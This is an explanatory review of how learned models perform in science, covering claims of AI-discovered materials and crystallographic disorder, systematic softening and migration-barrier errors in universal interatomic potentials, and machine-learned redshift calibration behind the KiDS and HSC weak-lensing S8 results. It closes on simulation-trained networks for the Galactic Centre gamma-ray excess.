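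Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, applied the stricter standard in a separate experiment. They tried to make 34 compounds that the Materials Project or two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly passed. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and many of the rest separated into other compounds. The result doesn't translate directly into a success rate for A-Lab, because these were mostly metallic compounds made by a different method, and another recipe might have worked for some of the failures.

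Di Gianluca and colleagues also had trouble establishing that their compounds were new. They had screened out known compounds mainly by the databases' own labels, but a later literature search turned up earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One of these was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the same label that A-Lab had used to choose its targets.

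A-Lab is still running, and Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in 2026 that it works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Checking every X-ray pattern by hand would remove much of that advantage, so the identification software has to improve. Ceder's group has since developed Dara, a program that considers several explanations for each pattern.

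### Disorder in GNoME's predictions

The same problem may affect much larger collections of predicted materials. Google DeepMind's GNoME project used learned models to predict up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. Leeman and colleagues noted that the GNoME paper did not mention compositional disorder.

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) developed a model that predicts from a compound's composition whether its elements would share sites. They estimated that 80–84% of GNoME's compounds would be disordered, a figure quoted in *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025). The University of Bayreuth, where one of the researchers works, said that most materials in the database could therefore have markedly different properties from those predicted.

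Part of the reason is that GNoME consists mostly of compounds with four or five elements, which offer more opportunities for mixing. But even among compounds with three elements, the model predicts disorder in 59–65% of GNoME's entries, compared with 35–39% of those in Alexandria, another large database.

A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Metals of similar size can often replace each other in a crystal, though similar size doesn't guarantee that they will mix. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) looked at 45,195 GNoME compounds that had four elements, at least three of them metals, and that its own model predicted could be made. In 39,067 of them, or 86%, at least two of the metals differed in atomic radius by less than 15%.

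The 80–84% figure itself comes from a learned model, which was trained on measured compounds and applied to compounds that mostly have not been made. The experiments by Di Gianluca and colleagues offer some support for the model. It had predicted a probability of disorder above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions, and 20% or less for the three new ordered ones. But these compounds came from other databases, and there are too few of them to confirm an estimate for GNoME.

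Far fewer GNoME entries match a known disordered compound. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found matches for only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000. The study treats this as a lower bound, because chemists have not explored many of the relevant combinations of elements. The two figures are compatible because a GNoME compound could be both disordered and new. The critics of A-Lab, by contrast, objected that its disordered products were already known.

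### MatterGen's demonstration compound

MatterGen, a model from Microsoft, generates new crystal structures instead of choosing from a list of candidates. As a demonstration, its developers had one of the proposed compounds, TaCr₂O₆, made in a laboratory. The product was disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971.

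The disagreement resembles the one over A-Lab. The experiment confirmed the prediction only if a disordered version of the predicted ordered structure counts as a match, and in that case the compound was not new.

Rediscovering a known compound can still be evidence that a model works, provided the compound was not in its training data. *MatterGen* (2023) describes another test based on this idea, in which the developers removed all structures for certain well-studied combinations of elements from the training data, then checked whether the model could recover the stable ones.

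Whether a generated crystal counts as new also depends on how researchers measure novelty. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined crystals generated by MatterGen and four other models, all trained on the same public dataset. It found that 81–92% either duplicated a training structure or could be produced from one by swapping elements. Standard software counts crystals in the second group as new because they don't exactly match anything in the training data. Chemists have often found real new compounds by swapping elements in known ones, so these crystals may well be useful, but a much simpler method could have produced them.

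## Learned force fields in materials simulation and screening

An interatomic potential, or force field, is a function that computes the total energy of a material's atoms and the force on each atom from their elements and positions. Researchers use it to simulate how atoms move. Experts used to write these functions by hand for particular materials, but researchers now fit learned potentials to energies and forces from density functional theory (DFT), the approximate quantum calculation behind the Materials Project. A "universal" potential covers most of the periodic table, so a researcher can download one and apply it to a new material without further training.

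A material's energy can be pictured as a landscape whose height depends on how the atoms are arranged. The force on an atom is the downhill slope, F = −dE/dx, where E is the energy and x the atom's position. Atoms at rest lie at the bottom of a valley. The valley's depth helps determine whether the material is stable, and its curvature determines how stiff the material is, how fast its atoms vibrate and, in part, how well it conducts heat. An ion moving through a battery material must cross a pass from one valley to the next. The height of that pass is the migration barrier, which a learned potential can get wrong even if it is accurate at the bottom of the valley.

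### Softening away from equilibrium

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*. The training data came from Materials Project calculations that use DFT to move the atoms step by step until the forces nearly vanish, so most of the recorded structures are close to an energy minimum. Deng and colleagues found that the predicted energy rises too slowly away from the minimum, an error they call softening.

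To measure it, they took 1,000 compounds that were not in the training data, simulated each at 1,000 K and compared the predicted forces with DFT forces in ten snapshots. They then plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means no systematic error, and a lower slope means the predicted forces are too weak. All three potentials had slopes below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds. For one lithium compound, CHGNet's slope was 0.86, so its forces were about 14% too weak.

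Forces that are too weak make the predicted vibrations too slow. The frequency of a simple spring varies with the square root of its stiffness, so a spring that is 14% too soft vibrates about 7% too slowly. The potentials underestimated the highest vibration frequency in more than 90% of 229 materials. They also mostly underestimated the energies of surfaces and defects, and the energy needed to mix calcium oxide with magnesium oxide. The mixing error would make the two oxides appear to mix at too low a temperature.

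The errors in migration barriers were large. On 470 paths for magnesium ions, the average error was 0.30 electronvolts (eV) for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet, and most of the predicted barriers were too low.

### How a barrier error changes a diffusion rate

The diffusion rate D depends exponentially on the barrier E:

D = D₀ exp(−E/kT)

where D₀ is a constant for the material, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 0.0259 eV.

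Suppose the true diffusion barrier is 0.40 eV and a soft potential gives 0.30 eV. If the prefactor D₀ is right, the predicted diffusion rate at room temperature is too high by a factor of exp(0.10/0.0259), or about 48. If diffusion limits how fast a battery electrode charges, an electrode predicted to charge in one hour would need about two days.

| Barrier too low by | Diffusion too fast at 300 K | Diffusion too fast at 1,000 K |
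|---|---|---|
| 0.06 eV | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.10 eV | 48 times | 3 times |
| 0.20 eV | 2,300 times | 10 times |
| 0.30 eV | 110,000 times | 30 times |

The same error matters much less at furnace temperatures than at battery temperatures. Its direction also matters, because softening makes poor conductors look like good ones, so a search for fast conductors will select them.

### False positives near the stability threshold

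Searches for stable crystals have a similar problem. In Matbench Discovery, Riebesell and colleagues asked 13 models to predict which of 215,488 hypothetical crystals DFT would find stable. About 33,000 were. The results for five universal potentials were:

| Potential | Average energy error (meV per atom) | Share of "stable" predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 75 | 44% |
| CHGNet | 63 | 51% |
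| MACE-MP-0 | 57 | 58% |
| SevenNet | 48 | 65% |
| EquiformerV2 + DeNS | 36 | 77% |

A model is most likely to misclassify crystals close to the stability threshold, where its average error exceeds their distance from the threshold. Riebesell and colleagues call this zone the "triangle of peril".

A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. CGCNN, an older model, had an average error of 138 meV per atom, and 44% of its "stable" predictions were correct. A variant trained on slightly distorted crystals had a lower error of 113 meV per atom, but only 39% of its "stable" predictions were correct. The variant's predictions were bunched more tightly around the stability threshold.

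All 13 models predicted too many stable crystals. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that the training data contained an unusually high share of stable materials, which biased the models towards low energies. If so, this error has much the same origin as softening.

Researchers can avoid most of the false positives by checking the highest-ranked candidates first. Of the 10,000 crystals that EquiformerV2 + DeNS ranked as most stable, about 97% were stable according to DFT. A group that can run only 10,000 DFT checks would therefore waste few of them. Even the correct predictions are for ordered crystals at absolute zero, so they don't rule out the disorder that complicated A-Lab's results.

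### Fine-tuning and broader training data

If a potential's forces are all too weak by the same factor, multiplying its energy by a constant corrects them. Deng and colleagues did this for CHGNet, using a single high-energy structure of the lithium compound to set the constant. The slope rose from 0.86 to 0.97, and the average force error on other structures of the compound fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

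These improvements take little compute, but rescaling removed only about 15% of the force error across the 1,000 compounds. The rest was not a uniform weakness, so one constant could not fix it. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each material with new DFT calculations, which is impractical for a search through thousands of candidates.

The more general remedy is to train on structures far from equilibrium. OMat24, a dataset of about 100 million structures, includes many with randomly displaced atoms and others from simulations of moving atoms. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OMat24 resolved the softening problem.

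Machine-learned potentials trained on the OMat24 dataset differ in how much they underestimate forces in high-energy structures. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares DFT forces in such structures with those from potentials of several sizes, trained on both OMat24 and older data. The largest potential's forces averaged 98% of the DFT values, but the smallest one's averaged only 86%. A large potential trained only on the older Materials Project data reached 97%.

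In this comparison, model size mattered more than the data. Deng and colleagues had mainly blamed the data, though they noted that the largest of their three potentials was also the least soft. M3GNet and CHGNet each have fewer than half a million parameters, so their softness may be partly due to their small size. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the underlying physical reasons as still unknown.

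### Tests on physical properties

The broadest recent test, *MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), covers ten potentials and 17 physical properties. It compares a version of MACE trained on the older Materials Project data with six potentials trained on newer or larger datasets. For heat conduction, the typical error fell from a factor of about 1.6 with the older potential to about 1.1 with the two trained on OMat24. The older potential overestimated ionic conductivity in 78% of simulations, as expected from softening, and its typical error was a factor of 2.3. The six newer potentials had typical errors of a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

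Predictions of migration barriers did not improve in the same way. For lithium ions, the older potential had an average error of 0.16 eV, and the newer ones had errors of 0.15 to 0.22 eV. At room temperature, errors of that size change the predicted diffusion rate by a factor of roughly 300 to 5,000.

Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam (2025), in *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions*, found even larger errors on 574 paths in battery materials. CHGNet and M3GNet underestimated 73% and 78% of the barriers. MACE-MP-0, SevenNet and Orb-v3 showed no clear bias in either direction, but the average errors of all five potentials were between 0.31 and 0.35 eV. A few very poor predictions contributed to this. Without the 17 paths on which every potential was wrong by more than 1 eV, the averages were 0.24 to 0.29 eV. (MACE-MP-0 had underestimated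 most barriers in Deng's test, but Bheemaguli and colleagues used a larger version and a different set of materials.)

The better potentials no longer show much of the systematic underestimate, but their barriers remain inaccurate. The conductivity results look much better, probably because they come from materials whose ions move fast enough for a DFT simulation to record the movement, and such materials tend to have low barriers. Bheemaguli and colleagues found that the potentials do best on low barriers. Below 0.25 eV, each potential was within 0.1 eV of DFT on more than half of the paths. In the highest range, above about 1.3 eV, none was that close on more than 21%.

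The potentials are more useful for rough sorting. With a cut-off of 0.5 eV between good and bad conductors, Orb-v3 classified 85% of the paths correctly and M3GNet 74%, compared with about 57% for labeling every path bad.

Average errors also exclude failed calculations. In Liu's test, between 91 and 144 of 1,681 migration paths did not converge, depending on the potential. These paths were often harder, since the other potentials had errors 30–50% larger on them. Failing on difficult materials can therefore lower a potential's average error.

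Some errors appear only when the affected property is tested. One potential, MACE-MPA, described solid yttrium correctly but gave negative energies for 22 of 27 yttrium surfaces, which would mean the metal releases energy when it splits. Two other potentials gave every caesium surface an energy of exactly zero, because they leave out interactions between atoms more than 5 Å apart, and neighbouring atoms in solid caesium are 5.3 Å apart.

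### Errors inherited from the quantum calculation

All the errors so far are differences between a learned potential and DFT. But DFT is itself an approximation, so the full error has two parts:

prediction − experiment = (prediction − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

A potential that reproduced DFT perfectly would still have DFT's own errors. Most of the training data come from a version of DFT called PBE, which tends to make solids too soft. Potentials trained on PBE data can therefore be too soft both because of PBE itself and because the data include too few high-energy structures. Adding more of these structures corrects only the second problem.

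Liu and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing eight bulk properties with experiment. Potentials trained on PBE data typically overestimated thermal expansion by 19% and underestimated stiffness by 13% and heat conduction by 22%. Potentials trained on r²SCAN, a more accurate version of DFT, had typical errors within 7% for all eight properties. In three pairs, the potentials had the same design and differed mainly in the version of DFT, so most of the improvement probably came from the better calculations.

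Training a potential on a more accurate version of DFT helps less when the potential's own errors are larger than the difference between the two versions. For molecules sticking to metal surfaces, r²SCAN was slightly closer to experiment than PBE, with an average error of 0.32 eV compared with 0.36 eV for PBE. But the potentials trained on r²SCAN had errors of 0.46–0.73 eV, no better than the 0.41–0.49 eV of those trained on PBE.

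Mixing calculation methods in one dataset causes another problem. PBE describes some electrons in transition metals poorly, so the Materials Project adds a correction, called Hubbard U, for eight metals in oxides or fluorides, but not for the pure metals. OMat24 follows the same rule. The energies calculated for nickel oxide and nickel metal are therefore not directly comparable, and training a potential on both provides no consistent energy for oxygen on a nickel surface.

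Liu and colleagues found that all four potentials trained on mixed data had average errors of 3 to 6 eV for oxygen-containing molecules on these eight metals. In simulations with two of the potentials, oxygen came off nickel surfaces when it should have stuck. Adding the correction to the reference calculations removed little of the error, which suggests that the mixture caused it. Potentials trained on MatPES, a dataset of about 430,000 structures calculated without the correction, did not have this problem, although MatPES is less than a hundredth the size of OMat24.

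The same inconsistency may now be limiting stability predictions. The largest potential trained by Kavanagh and colleagues has an average error of 20 meV per atom on the Matbench Discovery crystals, compared with 36 for the best potential in the table above. But the error is 27–48 meV for compounds containing vanadium, chromium, manganese or iron, which Kavanagh and colleagues attribute partly to the mixed calculations. Creed and colleagues note that the top benchmark scores are now so close that small gains may reflect inconsistencies in the reference data rather than better models.

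Liu and colleagues compared eight properties with experiment, but not migration barriers, so their barrier errors include only the force field's deviation from DFT and omit DFT's own error. Bheemaguli and colleagues put the typical error of a DFT barrier at about 0.06 eV, which alone changes the room-temperature diffusion rate by a factor of ten.

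## Galaxy distances and the disagreement over cosmic structure

For several years, the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), which photographed about 1,350 square degrees of sky, found matter in the universe to be less clumped than the standard model of cosmology predicts. Some physicists proposed changing the model. In 2025, the survey's final analysis, KiDS-Legacy, agreed with the prediction. Much of the change came from a better method of estimating galaxy distances, which relies on a learned model. New data and chance also contributed. Unlike most of the researchers in the earlier cases, the KiDS team had tested its results extensively before publishing them, so the question here is why those tests did not reveal more.

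### Weak lensing and S8

Gravity bends light, so the matter between Earth and a distant galaxy slightly distorts the galaxy's image. This effect, called weak lensing, is far too small to see in a single galaxy because galaxies naturally vary in shape. But light from galaxies that are close together in the sky passes through much the same matter, so their images tend to stretch in the same direction. Researchers measure this tendency, which reflects all matter, including dark matter, by averaging over millions of galaxies.

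They summarise the result as

S8 = σ8 √(Ωm/0.3)

where σ8 describes how much the density of matter varies between regions roughly 40 million light years in radius, and Ωm is the average density of matter as a fraction of the density that would make space flat. A universe with less matter but stronger clumping produces similar distortions, so lensing measures this combination better than it measures either number alone.

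The prediction is based on the Planck satellite's map of light from when the universe was about 370,000 years old. Cosmologists fit the standard cosmological model to that map and calculate how clumped matter should be today. They get S8 = 0.834 ± 0.016.

### Estimating redshift from colour

To calculate S8 from distorted images, researchers need the galaxies' distances. They use redshift, the fraction by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here. At a redshift of 1, every wavelength has doubled. A spectrum, which spreads the light out by wavelength, gives a precise redshift, but spectra of faint galaxies require long exposures. KiDS-Legacy uses 41 million galaxies, about 325 times as many as its main spectroscopic sample contains.

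Measuring a galaxy's colours takes much less telescope time than measuring its spectrum. KiDS and a partner survey photographed every galaxy through nine filters, from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared. Redshift moves the features of a galaxy's spectrum from one filter to the next, which changes its colours. To make the first redshift estimates, software compares each galaxy's colours with those of model galaxies at different redshifts, without using machine learning. These estimates are typically off by a few per cent, and for a few per cent of galaxies they are badly wrong. They are accurate enough to sort the galaxies into six broad bins by distance.

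The lensing calculation then needs the distribution of true redshifts in each bin, and above all its mean. *KiDS-Legacy* (Wright, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team estimates this distribution with a self-organising map, a simple neural network that arranges galaxies on a grid so that those with similar colours and brightness share a cell. For each bin, the team trains a map of 51 × 51 cells on galaxies whose redshifts are known from spectra, then places the lensing galaxies on it. Each galaxy with a spectrum represents the lensing galaxies in its cell. The team leaves out lensing galaxies in cells that have no spectra.

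Suppose a bin has two cells. Cell A contains 100 galaxies with spectra, all at redshift 0.5, and cell B contains 10, all at redshift 1.0. Their plain average redshift is 0.55. But if the survey has 1,000 lensing galaxies in each cell, the two cells should count equally, and the estimate rises to 0.75.

This corrects for a shortage of spectra in cell B only if the ten galaxies there are typical of the other 1,000. Spectroscopic surveys favour bright, nearby galaxies and those with strong spectral features. Two galaxies can have the same colours at different redshifts, and a spectrograph may measure a redshift for only one of them, for example because that galaxy's bright oxygen line falls within the spectrograph's range. If 50 of the lensing galaxies in cell B are at redshift 1.4 but never yield a usable spectrum, the true mean of the bin is 0.76, while the map still gives 0.75.

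An error of 0.01 is much smaller than the errors for individual galaxies, but averaging over millions of galaxies does not remove it. Light from more distant galaxies passes through more matter, so if researchers underestimate the distances, they need stronger clumping to explain the same distortions, and their estimate of S8 is too high. Wright, Hildebrandt and colleagues say that surveys of this generation must estimate mean redshifts to within about one per cent, because a larger error would bias the cosmological results by as much as the statistical uncertainty.

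The team reduces the problem in two steps. It first reweights the spectra towards the redshift distribution that a simulation predicts for the survey. It then runs the whole procedure on a simulated sky, where the true redshifts are known, and subtracts the remaining error. Cosmologists call this calibration. In the main simulation, SKiLLS, the remaining error ranged from 0.002 to 0.054 across bins.

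The correction depends on the simulation being accurate. When the team compared SKiLLS with an older simulation, MICE2, over the redshifts that both cover, the corrections differed by about 0.01 on average, and by nearly 0.02 in two of the six bins. The team therefore allowed for an uncertainty of at least 0.01 in every bin, several times the random scatter within SKiLLS.

### From disagreement to agreement

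*KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020) analysed the first 1,000 square degrees of the survey and found S8 = 0.759. This differed from the Planck value by 3σ, or three times the combined uncertainty. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 300 tries. *KiDS-1000* (2023) used better measurements of galaxy shapes and an updated analysis, and found 0.776, which was 2.3σ from Planck.

Like KiDS, nearly every other lensing survey of the past decade found a value below Planck's, though the gap was often smaller. Theorists proposed changes to the standard model that would slow the growth of structure. *A non-linear solution to the S8 tension?* (2022) explored a less radical explanation, that researchers had misjudged how matter clumps on small scales.

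Wright, Stölzner and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *KiDS-Legacy*, found S8 = 0.815, only 0.76σ below Planck. They also reported Σ8 = 0.821, which is 0.73σ from Planck. Σ8 replaces the square root in the formula with a power of 0.58 and is the combination that the new data measure best.

The size of the change surprised the team, so it reanalysed the old and new data in stages, starting from the 2023 version of KiDS-1000. The gaps below are for Σ8, so the first is larger than the 2.3σ reported for S8.

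| Stage | Gap from Planck | Change |
|---|---|---|
| KiDS-1000, 2023 version | 2.93σ | |
| New redshift method and simulation | 2.08σ | −0.85σ |
| Larger spectroscopic sample and new bins | 1.61σ | −0.47σ |
| Reprocessed images of the same area | 1.17σ | −0.44σ |
| Sixth, most distant bin and new model of galaxy alignment | 1.40σ | +0.23σ |
| Sky outside the KiDS-1000 area | 0.73σ | −0.67σ |

The first two changes account for 1.32σ of the total 2.2σ fall. Wright, Stölzner and colleagues call this about two thirds, though it is closer to 60%. They attribute the effect of the extra sky to statistical noise, meaning the new regions happened to give a higher value.

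These shares are approximate, because the second stage changed the bins as well as the spectra and a different order of stages could have given different shares. A gap measured in σ also depends on the size of the uncertainty. Adding the sixth bin widened the gap mainly by shrinking the error bars, while the estimate hardly moved.

Part of the rise in S8 since 2020 came before KiDS-Legacy. The value had already gone from 0.759 to 0.776 by 2023 without a new redshift calibration. The choice of angular scales may explain part of that increase, since leaving out the smallest scales shifts the 2020 result by 0.8σ.

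### Calibrating with a different simulation

The KiDS-Legacy team also tested how much its result depends on the simulation used to correct the redshifts. Replacing SKiLLS with MICE2 changed the mean redshift of any bin by at most 0.016, but the changes in the four most distant bins all went in the same direction. Σ8 rose from 0.821 to 0.836, a shift about as large as its entire uncertainty. (The best-measured power in the formula also changed slightly, from 0.58 to 0.60, so the two values are not perfectly comparable.)

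Wright, Stölzner and colleagues trust the SKiLLS result more because MICE2 is less realistic and stops at a redshift of 1.4, which cuts off much of the sixth bin. But the test shows that the answer can depend strongly on the simulation even when the survey data stay the same.

The test also rules out the idea that S8 was too low in the earlier results simply because the team had calibrated KiDS-1000 with the MICE2 simulation, since MICE2 gave a higher value than SKiLLS. The improvement must therefore have come from other parts of the new redshift method, or from how they interact with the simulation.

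### Why the earlier checks did not reveal the problem

The 2020 paper called its result "robust and dominated by statistical errors" after summarising the galaxy shapes in three ways, with excellent agreement, and varying its assumptions about measurement, astrophysics and modelling. *KiDS & Euclid* (2021) used another summary and still found a gap of about 2.8σ. But all these analyses started from the same galaxy catalogue, with redshifts from the same source, so their agreement was good evidence against a mistake in the statistics but weak evidence that the redshifts were correct.

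Yoon, Hoekstra and colleagues (2026), in *KiDS-1000 cosmic shear reanalysis using MetaCalibration*, later remeasured the shapes of the KiDS-1000 galaxies with a different method but kept the old redshift calibration. They found an S8 of 0.789, still 1.8σ from Planck, and concluded that the shape measurements had not caused the disagreement.

The team allowed for redshift errors in KiDS-1000, estimating their likely size from 100 simulated versions of its spectroscopic sample, each from a different part of a simulated sky. Wright, Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that if the real sample was unusual, none of the 100 may have resembled it. For KiDS-Legacy, they instead reproduced the real sample by searching the simulation for a close match to each galaxy with a spectrum.

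One weakness was the randomness in training the self-organising map, which makes two maps trained on the same data differ. Two maps might each reject 15% of the galaxies in a bin but reject different galaxies. The team had checked only that retraining changed the effective number of usable galaxies by no more than about 3%, and had concluded from this that the selection was stable. Rerunning KiDS-1000 with new maps moved S8 by up to about 0.5σ. The team now trains ten maps and weights each galaxy by the fraction of maps in which its cell contains a spectrum.

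There had also been a warning sign in KiDS-1000, where leaving out a single distance bin moved the value of Σ8 by up to 1.8σ. In KiDS-Legacy, the largest such shift was 0.24σ. Wright, Stölzner and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the better redshift calibration, although having more bins also makes each one matter less.

Another standard check looks for B-modes, patterns of distortion that lensing should hardly produce. KiDS-Legacy failed this check at first, and the team traced the failure to slightly misaligned images and removed 46.6 square degrees of sky. The check is useful for testing galaxy shapes but would not normally reveal a wrong mean redshift, because that changes the expected strength of the lensing pattern, not its type.

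### Blinded analysis

KiDS also uses blinded analysis, in which researchers make their decisions without knowing the real result. Without blinding, researchers who expect a particular answer may stop looking for mistakes once they get it.

The KiDS-Legacy team worked with three versions of the shape catalogue, one real and two with artificial changes that moved S8 by up to 2σ. The real one was equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value of S8, and an outside coordinator oversaw the process. Before learning which catalogue was real, the team completed the analysis, wrote most of the paper with all three sets of results, and decided how large a difference from KiDS-1000 they would accept. They wrote the discussion and conclusions afterwards.

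This makes it unlikely that the team steered the result towards Planck's, which matters because the new value is the one most cosmologists would have expected. The team did not change the main method after unblinding. But blinding does not reveal errors that all three versions share, such as a flawed redshift calibration. It also made the misaligned images harder to diagnose, because the team could not freely compare the new shapes with those in earlier catalogues, which might have revealed which version was real.

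After unblinding, the researchers found that one of their side tests had used uncorrected galaxy shapes because of a typing error. Fixing the error reduced the difference in that test from 0.3σ to 0.15σ and changed no conclusions.

### Checks with other redshift data

Galaxies cluster, so a survey galaxy is more likely to lie near a spectroscopic galaxy on the sky if the two are at the same redshift. Measuring this tendency at each redshift gives a second estimate of the redshift distribution in a bin. This estimate depends on positions instead of colours and mostly uses different spectra, so it is much closer to independent validation than another run of the map.

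For KiDS-Legacy, the two methods differed clearly only in the fourth bin, by about 2σ. Using the positions for the final calibration left the central value of Σ8 almost unchanged but increased its uncertainty by 23%. The check is weakest in the sixth bin, where its uncertainty is 0.09, because the available spectra extend only to a redshift of about 1.6.

In late 2026, a separate group recalibrated KiDS-Legacy and three other surveys with spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona (Fisher, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Direct Photometric Redshift Calibration of Weak Lensing Surveys for the DESI DR2*). To deal with the bias towards bright galaxies, the group used a different learned model, a neural network that takes a galaxy's position and its brightness in six filters and estimates how likely spectroscopists were to have observed it. If the probability was 25%,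 each observed galaxy of that kind counted four times. Below 10%, the weights would have been too noisy, so the group used redshifts estimated from photographs in many more filters.

The new mean redshifts are higher in five of the six bins:

| Bin | KiDS-Legacy | Fisher and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.400 ± 0.031 | +0.040 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.486 ± 0.024 | +0.022 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.617 ± 0.019 | +0.028 |
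| 4 | 0.781 | 0.804 ± 0.014 | +0.023 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.943 ± 0.013 | −0.008 |
| 6 | 1.279 | 1.343 ± 0.022 | +0.064 |

Only the difference in the sixth bin is much larger than the uncertainties, which are mostly due to the group's reliance on one small patch of sky, where an unusual concentration of galaxies would distort the estimates. The DESI spectra are probably not the main reason for the differences, because dropping all spectra and using only the many-filter estimates changed the means by no more than 0.008.

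Replacing the neural network with a model based on decision trees changed the means by at most about 0.005. An error specific to the network is therefore unlikely, but both models learned from the same data, so errors in that data could affect both.

Even with these different redshifts, S8 fell only from 0.815 to 0.808. Higher redshifts should lower S8, so a decrease is expected, but this one is small compared with the effect of a 0.016 change in the MICE2 test. This is probably because the two sets of redshifts differ in more than their means. In the first four bins, Fisher and colleagues placed most galaxies slightly closer than KiDS-Legacy had and added a tail of very distant ones, and these changes affect the lensing signal in opposite directions. Their looser limits on the mean redshifts may also have let the fit compensate for some of the difference. The agreement on S8 is therefore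 reassuring about the cosmology, but it does not show that either set of redshifts is right.

### The most distant galaxies in Hyper Suprime-Cam

Redshifts had a larger effect on the result of Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a deeper survey with a Japanese telescope in Hawaii. HSC sorts its galaxies into four redshift bins, and the last two cover 0.9 to 1.5. The HSC team had checked its redshifts against the positions of red galaxies, but the red galaxy sample ends at a redshift of 1.2, so the check covered only part of the third bin and none of the fourth. The team suspected that the neural networks it had used to estimate redshifts were biased in both bins.

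It therefore used the lensing data to determine how far to shift the two bins. The fit raised their redshifts by 0.076 and 0.157, with large uncertainties, and gave S8 = 0.776 ± 0.034. With tighter limits based on the original redshift estimates, S8 would have been 0.813. Leaving the redshifts free was cautious, but it could lower S8, because a fit can explain the same distortions with more distant galaxies and less clumping.

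Fisher and colleagues found that the two bins do have to shift to higher redshift, but only by 0.037 and 0.034. Another group, using DESI spectra and galaxy positions, found shifts of 0.043 and 0.050. The original shifts were larger, but their uncertainties were wide enough to make them statistically compatible with these. With Fisher's redshifts, HSC gives S8 = 0.815 ± 0.018, the same central value as KiDS-Legacy. For the other two surveys, the Dark Energy Survey and DECADE, the new redshifts broadly agree with the published ones.

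Yoon and colleagues think it may be too soon to consider the disagreement resolved. Some other measurements of how clumped matter is still give low values. Neighbouring galaxies can line up for reasons other than lensing, and changing the model of this alignment moves the KiDS-Legacy value of Σ8 by up to 0.54σ. Supernovae and black holes also push gas out of galaxies, which smooths the distribution of matter on small scales. KiDS-Legacy shows little sign of strong smoothing, but its data are too imprecise to measure the effect unless researchers assume that Planck's cosmology is correct.

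## Neural networks trained on simulated skies

The KiDS team used simulated skies to correct its redshifts, and switching to another simulation changed the result by about as much as its entire uncertainty. Astronomers who use simulation-based inference rely on simulations even more, because they have no other training data.

A conventional statistical analysis needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the observed data given the parameter values. For an image of thousands of overlapping sources, that formula is usually too complicated to calculate, but researchers may still be able to simulate the image. They draw parameter values at random from a plausible range, called the prior, and simulate what a telescope would record. They repeat this up to millions of times, train a neural network to recover the parameters from the simulated images, and then give it the real image. The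 network often outputs a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values.

Training on simulated skies only works if the simulator could plausibly have produced the real sky. Astronomers call the difference between simulated and real data the reality gap. It is a form of distribution shift, and its effect is hard to measure because nobody knows the right answers for the real sky.

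### Dark matter or pulsars at the Galactic Centre

NASA's Fermi telescope detects more gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way than known sources should produce. Astronomers discovered this excess in 2009. It extends about 10 degrees across the sky and is brightest at energies of 1–3 GeV (billion electronvolts). Dark matter particles could produce it by annihilating each other. It could also come from many millisecond pulsars that are too faint to detect individually. These are rapidly rotating neutron stars whose gamma-ray spectrum is similar to that of the excess.

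Dark matter should produce a smooth glow, while pulsars should make the image slightly grainy. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the excess contributes 1,000 photons. If the glow is smooth, each pixel gets one photon on average. If 100 pulsars contribute about ten photons each, nearly all the photons fall in fewer than 100 pixels. But if the same 1,000 photons come from a population of 100,000 pulsars, almost every photon comes from a different pulsar, and the image looks smooth.

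The graininess is also hard to measure because most gamma rays from this region are not part of the excess. Many come from cosmic rays hitting gas and starlight, and an error in the model of this background can look like either pulsars or dark matter.

In *Mind the gap*, Caron, Eckner and colleagues (2022) tested how much the background matters. They built three emission models, each of which contains the simpler ones as special cases. Model 1 has a nearly fixed background. Model 2 lets the strength of each background component vary separately. Model 3 also lets some of the components' energy spectra vary and adds two templates, or maps of expected emission, where the simpler models fitted poorly. For each model, they trained networks on simulated images and applied the networks to the same ten years of Fermi data.

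| Emission model | Adjustable parameters | Simulated images | Share of the excess due to pulsars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 1.0 million | 0.10 ± 0.07 |
| Model 2 | 17 | 1.8 million | about 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 24 | 2.4 million | 0.79 ± 0.24 |

These results come from simulations that include pulsars of any brightness. When Caron and colleagues left out pulsars bright enough for Fermi to detect individually, the share was 0.46 ± 0.36 with Model 2 and 0.93 ± 0.20 with Model 3.

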